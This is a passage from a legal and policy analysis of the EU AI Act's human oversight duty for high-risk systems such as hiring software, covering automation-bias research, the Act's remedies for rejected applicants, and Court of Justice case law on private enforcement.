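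Students who used the AI judged the average requirement correctly about 5.3 percentage points more often and took about a quarter less time. They sometimes accepted a wrong AI verdict where unaided students had judged correctly, but they corrected most of the AI's mistakes. Of 18 cases in which the creditor was asking for too much money, unaided students spotted 61% and aided students 94%. The difference is six cases, so the exact percentages deserve little weight.

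### What changes the catch rate

The research bears on all four of Article 26's requirements (competence, training, authority and support), though much more on some than on others.

Competence in the subject helps when there is a right answer, as the mammography results show. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, the odds of showing automation bias were less than a tenth as high for residents with more training as for those with less. With so few participants, the true effect could be much smaller. In the CV experiment, by contrast, previous hiring experience made no detectable difference. Kaya and Bogers cite a study by Dell'Acqua in which experienced recruiters did worse than inexperienced ones when using a high-quality AI, apparently because they stopped paying attention.

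The evidence for training people about bias is weaker. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (2025) reports that bias in the CV experiment dropped by 13% when participants first took an implicit association test. The paper itself presents the result more cautiously, because none of the direct comparisons behind that figure was statistically significant. In the Joint Research Centre's experiment, the warning about discrimination didn't make professionals any more sceptical of the generic model, and Green cites research in which automation bias persisted despite both training and explicit instructions to verify. A training slide on automation bias is therefore unlikely to help much. Practice on real cases, which the law students had, seems more promising, but both groups of students received it, so the experiment cannot show how much it contributed.

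Researchers have tested authority less than any other factor. Participants in these experiments were free to disagree, which many employees are not. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025) interviewed professionals for the longer report, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, and found that they put their employer's view ahead of their own idea of fairness and wanted clearer guidance on when to override. Only 13 people took part in this follow-up, but the finding is what one would expect from a recruiter with a target to meet.

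Overseers who are free to override an algorithm may also do so wrongly. Green points to American judges who regularly overrode algorithms that recommended releasing defendants before trial, often increasing detention and racial disparities. A high override rate can mean that overseers are catching mistakes or that they are making new ones. The number of overrides is close to useless to an authority inspecting a company unless somebody checks which ones were right.

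Support includes most of what an employer can change quickly, starting with time. Participants in the CV experiment had 48 seconds per candidate, while the recruiter with 400 applications has 36. The law students had up to ten minutes per case, while court staff in Los Angeles average about four. None of these experiments randomly varied the time limit, so they don't show how many more errors the recruiter would catch with three minutes per CV, for example.

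The information on the screen matters at least as much. According to the medical education review *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people defer more to AI when its output is harder to verify, and explanations do not reliably help. The professionals in Italy and Germany saw plus and minus signs showing how each characteristic had affected an applicant's grade. They could see how the model had reached its result, but not whether it was right. The law students, by contrast, saw the relevant passage in the file. A hiring tool could likewise show "years of experience: 0" next to the part of the CV it had read, so that a recruiter could see within seconds that it had misread the layout.

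More assistance is not always better, though. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), one type of AI assistance raised people's accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on questions the AI had answered correctly. On questions the AI had got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points and not statistically significant.

Paying people to be accurate has mixed results. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that offering raters a bonus equal to their hourly rate if they reached at least 80% accuracy did not make them more accurate, with or without AI assistance. In *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025), an image classification experiment with 180 participants, a dynamic incentive scheme reduced over-reliance, while static incentives encouraged people to game them. Neither experiment closely resembles the work of a personnel department, but paying recruiters per application processed presumably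 discourages accuracy.

### Is oversight the problem, or bad oversight?

Critics think the law requires oversight that people generally cannot provide. *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a Brookings piece by the researchers behind the CV experiment, argues that rules requiring a human in the loop fall short because people cannot adequately identify and correct AI bias. In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) compare the phrase "human in the loop" to greenwashing.

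*Humanwashing* also cites a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues of more than a hundred studies. On average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone, and the losses came in decision tasks. Combinations lost accuracy where the AI was better than the humans and gained accuracy where it was not. If that pattern holds, adding a human reviewer may help less as the systems improve. However, average accuracy is an imperfect measure of what the AI Act is meant to achieve. An overseer who wrongly overrules a few sensible rankings but corrects the result for an applicant whose CV the software garbled may lower the average and still prevent the more serious harm.

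Defenders of human oversight reply that most failures come from how organisations set up the work. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) presents an interdisciplinary framework in which effective oversight depends on whether errors are detectable, whether overseers can identify them, and whether the available interventions work. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) adds overseers' attention and motivation to these conditions. It warns that where such conditions are missing, overseers may rubber-stamp decisions and take the blame for outcomes they could not influence. Green had earlier made much the same point about blame, but as a reason to stop relying on oversight rather than to improve it.

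The critics and the defenders can both explain why a recruiter confirms 400 rejections in an afternoon. Cases in which capable people work under decent conditions are more informative. The very experienced radiologists still went wrong on more than half of the bad suggestions, which supports the critics. The defenders can point to the law students, who were new to the task but did well with enough time, a checklist and evidence they could verify.

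Each side is probably right about a different type of error. A recruiter can find a factual mistake, such as ten years of experience recorded as none, by checking the CV, and good organisation should considerably increase how often such mistakes are caught. But even a conscientious recruiter cannot detect a tendency to rank women slightly lower from any single CV, so somebody has to count the outcomes across hundreds of decisions. The Joint Research Centre's report therefore recommends monitoring the results of AI-assisted decisions, including overrides, in addition to testing the AI.

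This qualifies Green's first claim, that people cannot perform oversight, more than the second, that oversight rules make bad systems seem respectable. The professionals in Italy and Germany were nominally a human safeguard, but the generic model still produced discrimination. Green's proposed remedy also looks better than the bleak diagnosis might suggest. Before adopting an algorithm, a public agency would have to publish evidence that its form of oversight works and obtain approval after public review. Defenders of oversight could readily accept the evidence requirement, because they also want organisations to evaluate whether oversight works.

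### From the laboratory to the office

Experiments may overstate how well overseers catch mistakes. Participants know that researchers are watching, and sessions last a few hours at most. The mammography suggestions were wrong in 30% of the later cases, whereas a recruiter might see hundreds of good rankings before a bad one and have stopped checking by then. *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* argues for studying oversight in real workplaces over long periods, because people usually oversee AI alongside other tasks.

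But experiments can also make overseers look worse than they are in practice. Online volunteers have little reason to care about imaginary candidates, while professionals may know the job, have colleagues to ask and expect to answer for a bad decision. Recruiters at Jobindex corrected part of the skew in the software's suggestions, although many of the candidates they contacted never replied and the company does not know who got hired.

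Human reviewers can also miss serious defects when they work without AI. Worledge and colleagues examined a random sample of 92 default judgment requests in Los Angeles that court staff had handled without the AI assistant. Six had defects serious enough to rule out a judgment, such as a debt that was too old to sue over, and the court had rejected none of the six. In the experiment, students working without the assistant rejected 73% of cases with defects of this kind. The students had more time than the court's staff and a checklist the staff lacked, and they may also have been more willing to reject cases in general. If an employer's recruiters were already missing good candidates before it bought hiring software, their failure to spot the software's mistakes may be due as much to workload as to automation bias.

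## What does the EU AI Act itself allow affected people to do?

The AI Act allows affected people to complain to an authority and to demand an explanation of a decision. It also requires deployers to tell people that they are subject to a high-risk system, and it enables consumer organisations to bring collective actions. None of these provisions entitles the rejected applicant to damages, a second look at her CV, or a court order requiring the company to improve its oversight.

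| Provision | Who can use it | Against whom | What it achieves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice, Article 26(11) | People about whom an Annex III system makes or helps make decisions | The deployer | They learn that the system was involved |
| Complaint, Article 85 | Anyone with grounds to suspect an infringement | Any company or body bound by the Act | The authority takes the complaint into account |
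| Explanation, Article 86 | People significantly affected by a decision based on an Annex III system's output | The deployer | An account of the system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| Collective action, Article 110 | Designated organisations that represent consumers | Businesses | An order to stop, or redress that other laws already provide |

### Finding out about the system

Under Article 26(11), deployers must inform people that they are subject to a high-risk system if it makes or helps to make decisions about them. The company would owe this notice to everyone who applied, including those it invited to an interview. The preamble adds that the notice should describe the system's purpose and the type of decision, and should mention the right to an explanation. The article itself requires only that people be informed, so one sentence in the job advertisement might be enough.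 The company need not say who oversees the software or how long that person spends on each CV.

Even a bare notice matters, because a rejection letter written by software is hard to tell from any other. Deployers do not have to give this notice until 2 December 2027, because Article 26 belongs to the postponed part of the Act. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation including user/subject right entered into force* (2026) nevertheless lists the notice as a right already in force, with a grace period.

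### Asking for an explanation

*Article 86*, as reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, gives a right to an explanation to anyone subject to a decision that a deployer bases on the output of an Annex III system. The decision must have legal effects or affect the person in a similarly significant way. Losing the chance of a job is probably significant enough. The person must also believe that the decision has an adverse impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights. This last condition is easy to meet because the person does not have to prove that anyone violated their rights.

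The right does not cover systems that manage critical infrastructure, and other EU or national laws can restrict it. It also applies only where other EU law does not already grant the same right, so the GDPR's right to information takes precedence where the two overlap.

The company cannot avoid explaining the software's role by pointing out that a recruiter made the final decision, because Article 86 covers decisions "taken by the deployer" with the help of a system. It might have a better argument under the preamble, which describes decisions based "mainly" on the system's output. A company whose recruiter had read every CV could argue that the ranking was only one factor, but it would have to show that the recruiter really assessed the candidates.

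If the applicant succeeds, she is entitled to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. The company might truthfully explain that the software ranked 400 people, the recruiter confirmed the bottom of the list without changes, and the applicant scored poorly because the software found no relevant experience. She would see the mistake at once, but Article 86 does not oblige the company to correct it. It also doesn't clearly require the company to reveal the recruiter's training, workload or power to overrule the ranking, all of which Article 26(2) regulates.

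How much an explanation must contain is disputed. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026), which uses credit scoring as its example, argues that technical methods for generating explanations are inadequate and that "explanation" should be interpreted broadly. If a bank tells a customer that her postcode lowered her credit score by 20 points, she learns how the score was calculated, but not whether the bank was entitled to count her postcode against her. On the broad interpretation, the bank would have to justify the decision, so someone there would first have to consider whether it was justified.

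Article 86 is the only one of these provisions that names both the person who holds a right and the organisation that must fulfil it. If the company ignored the applicant's request for an explanation, she could probably ask a national court to order one, although the article mentions neither a court nor a deadline. It is less certain that the company could be fined, because Article 99(4), which sets the maximum fines for most breaches, does not list Article 86. Fines for refusing an explanation therefore depend on each member state's own penalty rules.

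### Whether Article 86 already applies

Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026 under the general rule in Article 113. The 2026 amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. A consumer manual that Austria's social affairs ministry wrote before the amendment gives the same date (Sozialministerium, 2025).

However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines what counts as high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. In a presentation to national officials, circulated as the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII* (2025), the Commission reasoned that no AI system is high-risk until Section 1 applies. Article 86 may therefore already apply, but it has no practical effect because it does not yet bind anyone.

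The Commission was talking about its own proposal, under which the start of the high-risk rules depended partly on whether standards and other support were ready. The Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates instead, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The change doesn't affect the Commission's reasoning, because both versions postpone Article 6.

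The argument that applicants can already rely on Article 86 is weak. It rests on the article's direct reference to systems "listed in Annex III", a list that already exists, and on the fact that the legislature could have postponed Article 86 when it rewrote Article 113, which suggests that the article should have some effect now. But the Act's general definitions do not include "high-risk AI system", and Annex III presents its entries as high-risk under Article 6(2). If Article 86 applied without Article 6, the exceptions for minor and preparatory tasks would also be missing, and a company that uses software only to file CVs would owe explanations that it will no longer owe in 2028.

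The exemption for systems already on the market causes a more lasting problem. Article 111(2) frees their operators from "this Regulation", not just from Chapter III, so read literally, it exempts them from Article 86 too. People rejected with the help of an exempt system would then have no right to notice or an explanation.

A court might hesitate to accept that literal reading, because it would also free older high-risk systems from the Act's general transparency rules in Article 50, such as the duty to tell people that they are talking to a chatbot. FEDIL's *AI Act update* (2026), a briefing from Luxembourg's industry federation, treats those rules as binding on all systems they cover, regardless of when they reached the market.

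As of December 2026, Article 86 is in force, but a company can safely refuse a request that relies on it alone. From 2 December 2027, people will be able to use it, at least against new or substantially redesigned systems.

### Complaining to an authority

Complainants under Article 85 need not have suffered harm themselves. A trade union or the overworked recruiter could complain about the company's recruitment. Article 85 has also applied since August 2026, but complaints about poor oversight have to wait until the oversight duty applies. Complaints about prohibited practices, such as software that infers employees' emotions at work, are already possible.

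Applicants can also use a complaint to challenge a vendor's assessment that its system is not high-risk. The Commission told the Council of the EU in a presentation that anyone who suspects a vendor of circumventing the high-risk rules can complain. Under Article 80, the authority can then override the vendor's assessment and impose a fine if the vendor misclassified the system to avoid the rules.

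The Act leaves the procedure to the authorities. Article 85 sets no deadline and does not require them to give reasons, report the outcome or offer an appeal. Sacchetto and Carrer, writing for two Italian civil society groups, warn in *Ensuring rights in the age of AI* that differences between countries could undermine the protection. They recommend a standard national procedure with a proper investigation, technical experts where necessary, and a right to appeal.

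The complaint procedure is so thin because it derives from product regulation. Micklitz and Sartor (2024), in *Compliance and Enforcement in the AIA through AI*, trace the Act's enforcement model to EU market surveillance law, under which authorities check products such as toys and machines. Complaints under that law serve mainly to alert authorities to possible problems. Someone who reports a toaster that gives electric shocks wants it taken off the shelves and doesn't need an official ruling on their own case. The rejected applicant does want such a ruling, which market surveillance law was not designed to provide.

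Her best argument that the authority must investigate is Article 79, under which an authority with sufficient reason to believe that a system presents a risk "shall" evaluate it. A detailed complaint with evidence might provide sufficient reason, but the authority judges this itself, and the evaluation concerns the system, not her application. To challenge a refusal, she would have to rely on national administrative law. In Germany, for instance, she would generally have to show that the authority's duty exists to protect her personally, which raises the same difficulty as suing the company.

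### What the Parliament wanted in 2023

The Parliament tried to give complainants more rights in its changes to the Commission's proposal, which it adopted on 14 June 2023. Micklitz and Sartor count 771 amendments and write that most of those on the Act's crucial aspects made it into the final version. The amendments that created new rights for individuals were less successful.

| Subject | Parliament's version, June 2023 | Final Act |
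|---|---|---|
| Notice | Must state the system's purpose, the type of decision and the right to an explanation | Bare duty, with these details only in the preamble |
| Complaint | Authority must report progress and outcome | Authority must take the complaint into account |
| Inactive authority | Complainant can go to court if the authority does not handle the complaint or report back within three months | No provision |
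| Explanation | System's role, main parameters and related input data | System's role and main elements of the decision |
| Collective action | Consumer organisations can sue over breaches | The same |

The Parliament had largely copied the rules on complaints from the GDPR. Losing the right to sue an inactive authority probably hurts applicants most, because an authority can then ignore a complaint. Losing access to input data also matters, because an applicant who could see what the software had extracted from her CV would not need to rely on the company to notice the error.

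The Parliament's version contained no express right to damages or human review either, and no right to sue a deployer over poor oversight. The negotiators therefore rejected lawsuits against authorities, but the Parliament's amendments had not proposed lawsuits against companies. A company could argue that a legislature unwilling to let people sue a regulator for failing to act is unlikely to have wanted them to sue the companies it regulates. The applicant could answer that a regulator's priorities and a company's wrongdoing are different matters, and that the drafting history does not address lawsuits over a company's wrongdoing.

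### Fines

Under Article 99(4), a deployer that breaches its obligations under Article 26 faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized enterprises, the limit is the lower of the two figures. The 2026 amendment extended this lower limit to "small mid-caps", the next size up. For an employer in that category with a turnover of €100 million, the maximum has fallen from €15 million to €3 million.

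When setting a fine, authorities consider factors including how many people the breach affected and how much damage they suffered, so harm to job applicants can raise the fine. Each member state decides whether, and how far, its own public bodies can be fined. A welfare office that lets untrained staff confirm risk scores may therefore face no financial penalty, although people who depend on benefits have more to lose than most job applicants.

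### The AI Office's new powers

The amendment also strengthened the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the largest AI developers. The Office is now exclusively responsible for systems built on a general-purpose model by the company or group that developed the model, and for systems that are part of very large online platforms or search engines. Exceptions include law enforcement and much of the financial sector.

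The AI Office's exclusive responsibility covers deployers only if they also provide the system or belong to the same group as its provider. If the company in the hiring example licenses a recruitment agent from a major model developer, the AI Office supervises the developer, but the national authority still supervises the company's recruiters. If a developer uses its own agent to hire staff, the AI Office supervises it as both provider and deployer.

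The AI Office can enter business premises, copy records, question staff and order a company to explain how its system works. It can impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily income or turnover until a company complies. It can also fine companies for breaches that Article 99(4) does not list, so it could punish a refusal to explain a decision as Article 86 requires, which some national authorities perhaps could not do.

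The AI Office "may" use these powers in response to a complaint under Article 85, but complainants cannot require it to. If a national authority sends a reasoned request, the AI Office must reply within four months, either saying that it will use its powers or explaining why it won't. The legislature evidently could have guaranteed complainants a timely, reasoned answer too, but it gave that guarantee only to authorities. An affected person's most promising route to the AI Office may therefore be to persuade their national authority to send such a request.

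Suing the AI Office would be difficult. EU treaty law generally lets individuals take an institution to court for inaction only if it failed to address a measure to them, and the Act does not require the AI Office to address anything to complainants. The AI Office can also close a case by accepting a company's promises to improve, without asking the person who complained. But it must publish such decisions and its findings of non-compliance, which could be useful evidence in a later lawsuit.

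### Whether the authorities are ready

For most employers, enforcement will depend on national authorities, which member states should have designated by 2 August 2025. Some states missed that date, which was one reason for the postponement, but the preamble to the European Union's amendment does not give the number. Once designated, an authority also needs staff who can judge whether a recruitment department gives its reviewers enough time and freedom to disagree with the software.

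In its December 2025 presentation, the Commission estimated that it would need 53 more full-time staff for the AI Office's new tasks, 15 of whom it could move from other work. If member states kept those tasks, they would need 117 people in total. None of the staff in either estimate would routinely inspect ordinary employers. The Commission based these figures on its own proposal, and the final law gave the AI Office somewhat more to supervise.

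Public bodies that enforce fundamental rights, such as equality bodies, could also help. Under the amended Article 77, they can obtain documents from the market surveillance authority, which must request them from the provider or deployer if necessary. An equality body looking into the applicant's case might therefore see records that she could not get herself. States had to name these bodies by 2 November 2024, and Sacchetto and Carrer report that Italy missed the deadline.

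### Collective actions

Article 110, which has applied since 27 July 2026, adds the AI Act to the list of laws covered by the Representative Actions Directive. The directive lets designated organisations, typically consumer associations, sue businesses over infringements that harm or may harm consumers' collective interests. A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) advises companies to keep compliance records strong enough to withstand collective claims as well as scrutiny by regulators.

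An organisation can seek an injunction without a mandate from any individual, and it does not have to prove that anyone suffered a loss or that the business was at fault. This is the closest the Act comes to a court order enforcing the oversight duty. Suppose that in 2028, a bank has untrained staff confirm hundreds of credit scores a day. A consumer association could ask a court to prohibit the practice without showing that any customer would otherwise have got a loan.

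The directive lets organisations claim compensation on behalf of consumers only where EU or national law already provides for it. Article 110 therefore allows groups to bring existing damages claims but does not create a new right to compensation.

The directive protects consumers, which it defines as people acting for purposes outside their trade, business, craft or profession. A court would probably not treat the rejected applicant as a consumer, because she applied for the job to practise a profession. In *ROI Land Investments* (2022), a cross-border dispute involving an employee, the Court of Justice held that "profession" includes employed work. The case concerned other EU laws, but their definition of a consumer is very similar. She could argue that an unemployed person or a student has no profession yet, and that she is at least as vulnerable as a bank customer. If the court still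 decided that she was not a consumer, a consumer association could not bring a case under the directive for her and the other 399.

Collective actions will therefore protect people unevenly. Borrowers and people seeking health or life insurance are usually consumers, while job applicants and employees are usually not. People claiming welfare benefits may not be able to use them either, because the directive covers only traders and a welfare office does not normally act as one.

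National legislatures could close part of this gap. They may allow collective actions that are not limited to consumers, as the Netherlands already does. Article 2(11) of the AI Act also lets states keep or introduce rules on employers' use of AI that are more favourable to workers (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). A state could therefore let trade unions enforce the oversight duty in court. It is less clear whether "workers" includes job applicants.

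### The remedies that recital 170 takes for granted

Article 27 comes closest to recognising that the Act lacks remedies. It requires public bodies, private providers of public services, and certain lenders and insurers to assess a high-risk system's impact on fundamental rights before they first use it. The assessment must describe how people will oversee the system and the arrangements for complaints. Ordinary private employers do not have to do this assessment, and Article 27 does not entitle anyone to a new decision.

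In recital 170 of the preamble, the legislature explains the lack of remedies by saying that EU and national law already provide effective ones for people whose rights and freedoms AI systems adversely affect. The right to complain is meant to add to these. Article 85 leaves other administrative and judicial remedies untouched, so a company cannot argue that a dissatisfied applicant may only complain to the authority.

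But a recital cannot create a remedy, and this one is accurate only to the extent that other laws provide remedies. If the ranking software had put women at a disadvantage, the applicant could sue under equality law. If a welfare office had refused her a benefit, she could appeal. In her actual case, the software misread an unusual layout and an overworked recruiter didn't notice. She had no contract with the company and no right to the job, and nobody discriminated against her. Data protection law may still help, because the company based its decision on inaccurate personal data.

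For compensation, Sacchetto and Carrer point to the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, which mainly makes manufacturers and suppliers liable for defective products. It does not cover an employer that gives its recruiter 36 seconds per candidate. Recital 170 therefore helps the applicant only if poor oversight violated a right she already has, and it leaves open whether Article 26 itself gives her such a right.

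## Does EU law turn the oversight duty into an individual right?

EU law probably does not entitle the rejected applicant to damages merely because the company breached Article 26(2). She has a better argument for a court order requiring the company to comply. The AI Act expressly grants neither remedy, but the EU's Court of Justice has several times required national courts to hear private claims under rules that do not mention such claims, though it has also declined several times. According to Wolters Kluwer, the Court still has no clear criteria, so predictions have to start from the individual cases.

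### What direct effect would give the applicant

The AI Act is a regulation, so it is law in every member state without a national statute to implement it. This quality, called direct applicability, belongs to the regulation as a whole and does not mean that each article gives someone a right. Article 96, for instance, requires the Commission to issue guidelines, a duty that gives a job applicant little to rely on in court. Individuals can rely on a provision before a national court only if it has direct effect, which requires it to be clear, precise and unconditional.

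In *Monte Arcosu* (2001), an Italian farming company relied on EU regulations that gave advantages to full-time farmers. The regulations left member states to decide which companies qualified. The Court held that, without national rules on that point, the company could not derive any rights from the regulations, even though they were directly applicable.

If a provision of a regulation has direct effect, people can generally rely on it against a private employer as well as a public one. A directive, by contrast, cannot by itself impose duties on a private company. Member states must first turn it into national law.

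Article 26(2) is clear about who must do what. It is also unconditional, because a company can comply without waiting for a national statute or the Commission's guidelines. But it may not be precise enough, because the word "necessary" is open-ended and the company is free to organise its own resources.

A provision with an open-ended word can still have some direct effect. In earlier cases on air pollution, the Court accepted that governments could choose their own measures, but it let individuals ask a national court whether those measures stayed within the legal limits. Following that approach, a court could apply Article 26(2) in obvious cases, such as when an overseer has no training or the company forbids them to overrule the ranking. It would probably hesitate to decide how many seconds EU law requires an overseer to spend on each CV.

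Article 26(2) therefore probably has direct effect, at least for gross failures. That does not settle whether the applicant can claim compensation, because a rule can make an organisation's duty clear without giving a particular person a right to damages. In *JP v Ministre de la Transition écologique and Premier ministre* (2022), the Court of Justice held that direct effect is neither necessary nor sufficient for a claim to damages from a member state.

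Article 26(2) could give individuals a right even though it does not use the word "right". Since *Van Gend en Loos* (1963), the Court has held that individuals also acquire rights from obligations that EU law imposes on others in a clearly defined way. The dispute is about which obligations have that effect.

### Cases in which the Court required a private claim

Bernard Crehan, an English publican, took on two leases in 1991 that obliged him to buy his beer from the brewery Courage at list prices. He alleged that independent pubs paid substantially less. When Courage sued him for £15,266 of unpaid beer, Crehan argued that the arrangement breached EU competition law and claimed damages. English law did not allow a party to an illegal agreement to claim damages.

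In *Courage Ltd v Bernard Crehan* (2001), the Court of Justice held that English law could not bar Crehan's claim for damages just because he had signed the agreement at issue. The Treaty's ban on anticompetitive agreements would lose practical effect if people could not claim for the losses such agreements cause. The prospect of damages also discourages these agreements, which are often secret.

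This reasoning rests on the principle of effectiveness, under which national remedies must not leave EU law without practical force. In its milder form, the principle only stops states from making an existing right excessively difficult to use. In *Courage*, the Court went further and used it to require that a claim exist. But the Court also described the ban on anticompetitive agreements as fundamental to the internal market, and a duty to train recruiters is hard to describe that way.

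A dispute about grapes is closer to the applicant's situation. Muñoz, a Spanish grower, complained several times to the British inspectorate that an importer was selling Superior Seedless grapes under other names, such as White Seedless and Coryn. EU regulations required the correct name on the package. The inspectorate took no action, so Muñoz sued the importer in 1998. The High Court found that the importer had broken the rules but held that growers had no right to sue over the breach.

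By contrast, the Court of Justice held in *Antonio Muñoz y Cia SA v Frumar Ltd* (2002) that a trader must be able to enforce the rules against a competitor in civil proceedings. The court reasoned that such lawsuits supplement the work of the authorities and discourage practices that are "often difficult to detect".

*Muñoz* is probably the applicant's best precedent. As with the AI Act, the grape rules in that case were in regulations, public authorities enforced them, and nothing in the text gave competitors a right to sue. The Court wrote that regulations confer rights on individuals by their very nature, which would settle the matter in the applicant's favour if taken literally. But the Court then examined the purpose of the grape rules, and it would have had no reason to do so if every provision of every regulation created rights. One purpose was fair competition, so competitors were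 the obvious people to enforce the rules.

The facts of the case help the applicant more than the stated reason does. Muñoz had reported the mislabelling more than once, so the inspectorate did not need to detect it. The lawsuit made up for the inspectorate's failure to act, and an applicant whose complaint under Article 85 goes unanswered would be in much the same position. However, Wolters Kluwer treats the case as authority for damages, while Muñoz had asked for an order to stop the importer's sales under the wrong names.

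In the Court of Justice's *Mercedes-Benz Group* (2023), a buyer identified as QB sought damages from the manufacturer of a used Mercedes diesel, which he had bought from a dealer for €29,999 in March 2014. The car's software reduced the recirculation of exhaust gases at low outside temperatures, which increased emissions. QB argued that the manufacturer had installed a prohibited defeat device.

The Court accepted that the ban on defeat devices has the general aim of protecting the environment. But a related directive required manufacturers to give buyers a certificate that the car complied with EU law when it was made. This created a "direct link" between manufacturer and buyer, so the rules, read together, also protected individual buyers. Member states therefore had to give buyers a right to compensation if a prohibited device caused them damage.

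The Court of Justice has since applied the same approach in *CM and DS v Volkswagen AG* (2025). Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of European Union interprets right to compensation* reports that a manufacturer cannot escape liability just because an authority approved the vehicle type or the device. By analogy, if people could sue over poor oversight, a company could hardly defend itself by pointing out that an inspector had once found its procedures acceptable.

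### Cases in which the Court left compensation to national law

Peter Paul and other savers had deposited money with BVH, a German bank that filed for bankruptcy in 1997 (Agence Europe, 2004). A court in Bonn awarded each claimant €20,000 because Germany had been late to implement the EU's deposit guarantee rules, according to the Court of Justice's French press release, *Arrêt de la Cour dans l'affaire C-222/02*. The savers wanted the German state to pay the rest of their losses, arguing that its regulator had supervised the bank badly.

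In *Peter Paul, Cornelia Sonnen-Lütte, Christel Mörkens v Bundesrepublik Deutschland* (2004), the Court of Justice held that the EU's banking directives did not entitle savers to demand proper supervision or to hold the state liable when it was defective, provided that they received the compensation guaranteed for deposits. A law can therefore aim to protect savers and require an authority to supervise banks without giving savers a claim when the supervision fails.

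In *Genil 48* (2013), two Spanish companies had bought interest rate swaps from banks and argued that the banks had not properly checked whether the product was right for them. An EU directive required such checks. According to Sierek, in *Private Enforcement als Innovationshemmnis?*, the Court accepted that the directive protected individual interests but left the consequences of a breach to national law, within the limits of the principle of effectiveness.

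Elisabeth Schmitt received breast implants in 2008 and had them removed in 2012, after the French authorities discovered that the manufacturer had used industrial silicone. The manufacturer was insolvent, so Schmitt claimed €40,000 from TÜV Rheinland, the German company that had certified the manufacturer's quality system. TÜV had visited the factory eight times in about ten years, always with advance notice, and had never checked the business records or ordered that the implants be inspected.

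The Court of Justice's judgment in *Elisabeth Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland LGA Products GmbH* (2017) weakens the rejected applicant's case. The judges held that the certifier's involvement was meant to protect patients, a purpose that Article 26(2) does not expressly state for affected persons. Yet they left the certifier's liability to national law because the directive did not regulate it. Even a requirement that certifiers carry liability insurance did not imply a right to compensation under EU law.

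In the air pollution case, JP blamed the French state for health problems that began in 2003. The Court of Justice agreed that the EU directives, which set exact limits for pollutants, imposed fairly clear and precise obligations. But it held that these obligations gave individuals no right to damages under EU law, because they pursued the general objective of protecting human health and the environment as a whole. Richelle (2023), in *C-61/21 Ministre de la Transition Écologique*, notes that the Court departed from the opinion of Advocate General Kokott, its independent adviser in the case, so the point was at least arguable.

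JP could still demand that the authorities obey the law, because people directly affected by excessive pollution can ask a court to order a proper air quality plan. The judges based this on the principle of effectiveness, "to which affected individuals are entitled to contribute" by going to court. They held that this did not make the pollution limits a basis for damages, though national law could be more generous.

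| Case | Who the defendant was | Kind of EU rule | What EU law required |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Courage* | A party to the disputed agreement | Treaty | A damages claim |
| *Muñoz* | The business that broke the rule | Regulations | A civil claim by a competitor |
| *Mercedes-Benz* | The business accused of breaking the rule | Directive and regulation | A damages claim by the buyer |
| *Peter Paul* | The state, as supervisor of a bank | Directives | Nothing beyond the deposit guarantee |
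| *Genil 48* | The banks accused of breaking the rule | Directive | Consequences left to national law |
| *Schmitt* | The certifier of a manufacturer | Directive | Liability left to national law |
| *JP* | The state | Directives | A way to demand compliance, but no damages |

The applicant can distinguish two of the unfavourable cases fairly easily. The savers and Schmitt sued an organisation that had failed to stop somebody else's wrongdoing, whereas the hiring company made the decision about the applicant itself. *Genil 48* is harder to distinguish, because the claimants there sued the banks that had allegedly neglected their own duties.

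Some German scholars attribute the difference to the form of the law, because all the refusals concerned directives. That would help the applicant, since the AI Act is a regulation. But the form of the law cannot fully explain the difference, because a directive required the certificate that was decisive in *Mercedes-Benz*.

### Sierek's test

Sierek thinks the judgments contradict each other less than they seem to. On Sierek's reading, member states must provide a private claim only if EU law would otherwise lack sufficient practical force. An EU rule's aim of protecting individuals is not enough. German scholars call this functional subjectivisation, meaning that individuals get a claim because their help is needed to enforce the law. The grower in *Muñoz* could help enforce the rules by suing, whether or not the legislature had growers in mind.

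Member states are normally free to choose how they enforce EU law, so a claimant has to give a special reason why fines and orders are not enough. Sierek derives two such reasons from the cases:

- The authorities can hardly detect breaches, as with secret agreements between businesses.
- The rule governs how private parties must behave towards each other, and a damages claim is necessary to make it work.

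Sierek applies the test to each provision separately and expects claimants to satisfy it often. The examples in a footnote include Article 14, on design for human oversight, and Article 26(1) to (7) and (11), which include the oversight duty but also the duties to keep logs and use suitable input data. Sierek does not explain there how each paragraph meets the test, so the footnote is better evidence that the argument is worth taking seriously than that it is correct.

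The first reason applies only partly to Article 26(2). An inspector can ask for training records and quickly discover that the recruiter never attended a course, but the applicant cannot see those records. Crehan knew what he paid for beer, and Muñoz recognised its own grapes, whereas a rejected applicant usually knows only that she was rejected. She has better information than the authority on one point, because an explanation under Article 86 could show her a mistake that the recruiter missed. The authority would notice that mistake only if somebody compared the output with her CV.

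The second reason is more doubtful. Article 26(2) governs how the company chooses and equips its own overseers and prescribes no conduct towards applicants. Oversight makes sense only because the system affects people outside the company, but the same is true of bank supervision and medical certification, and that did not help the savers or Schmitt.

*Genil 48* is also a problem for the test itself. Sierek argues that the Court did not find a concrete duty towards the injured parties in that case, but a bank that must check whether a product suits its client seems to owe that client a very specific duty. It is hard to see why a recruiter's training should create a stronger private relationship.

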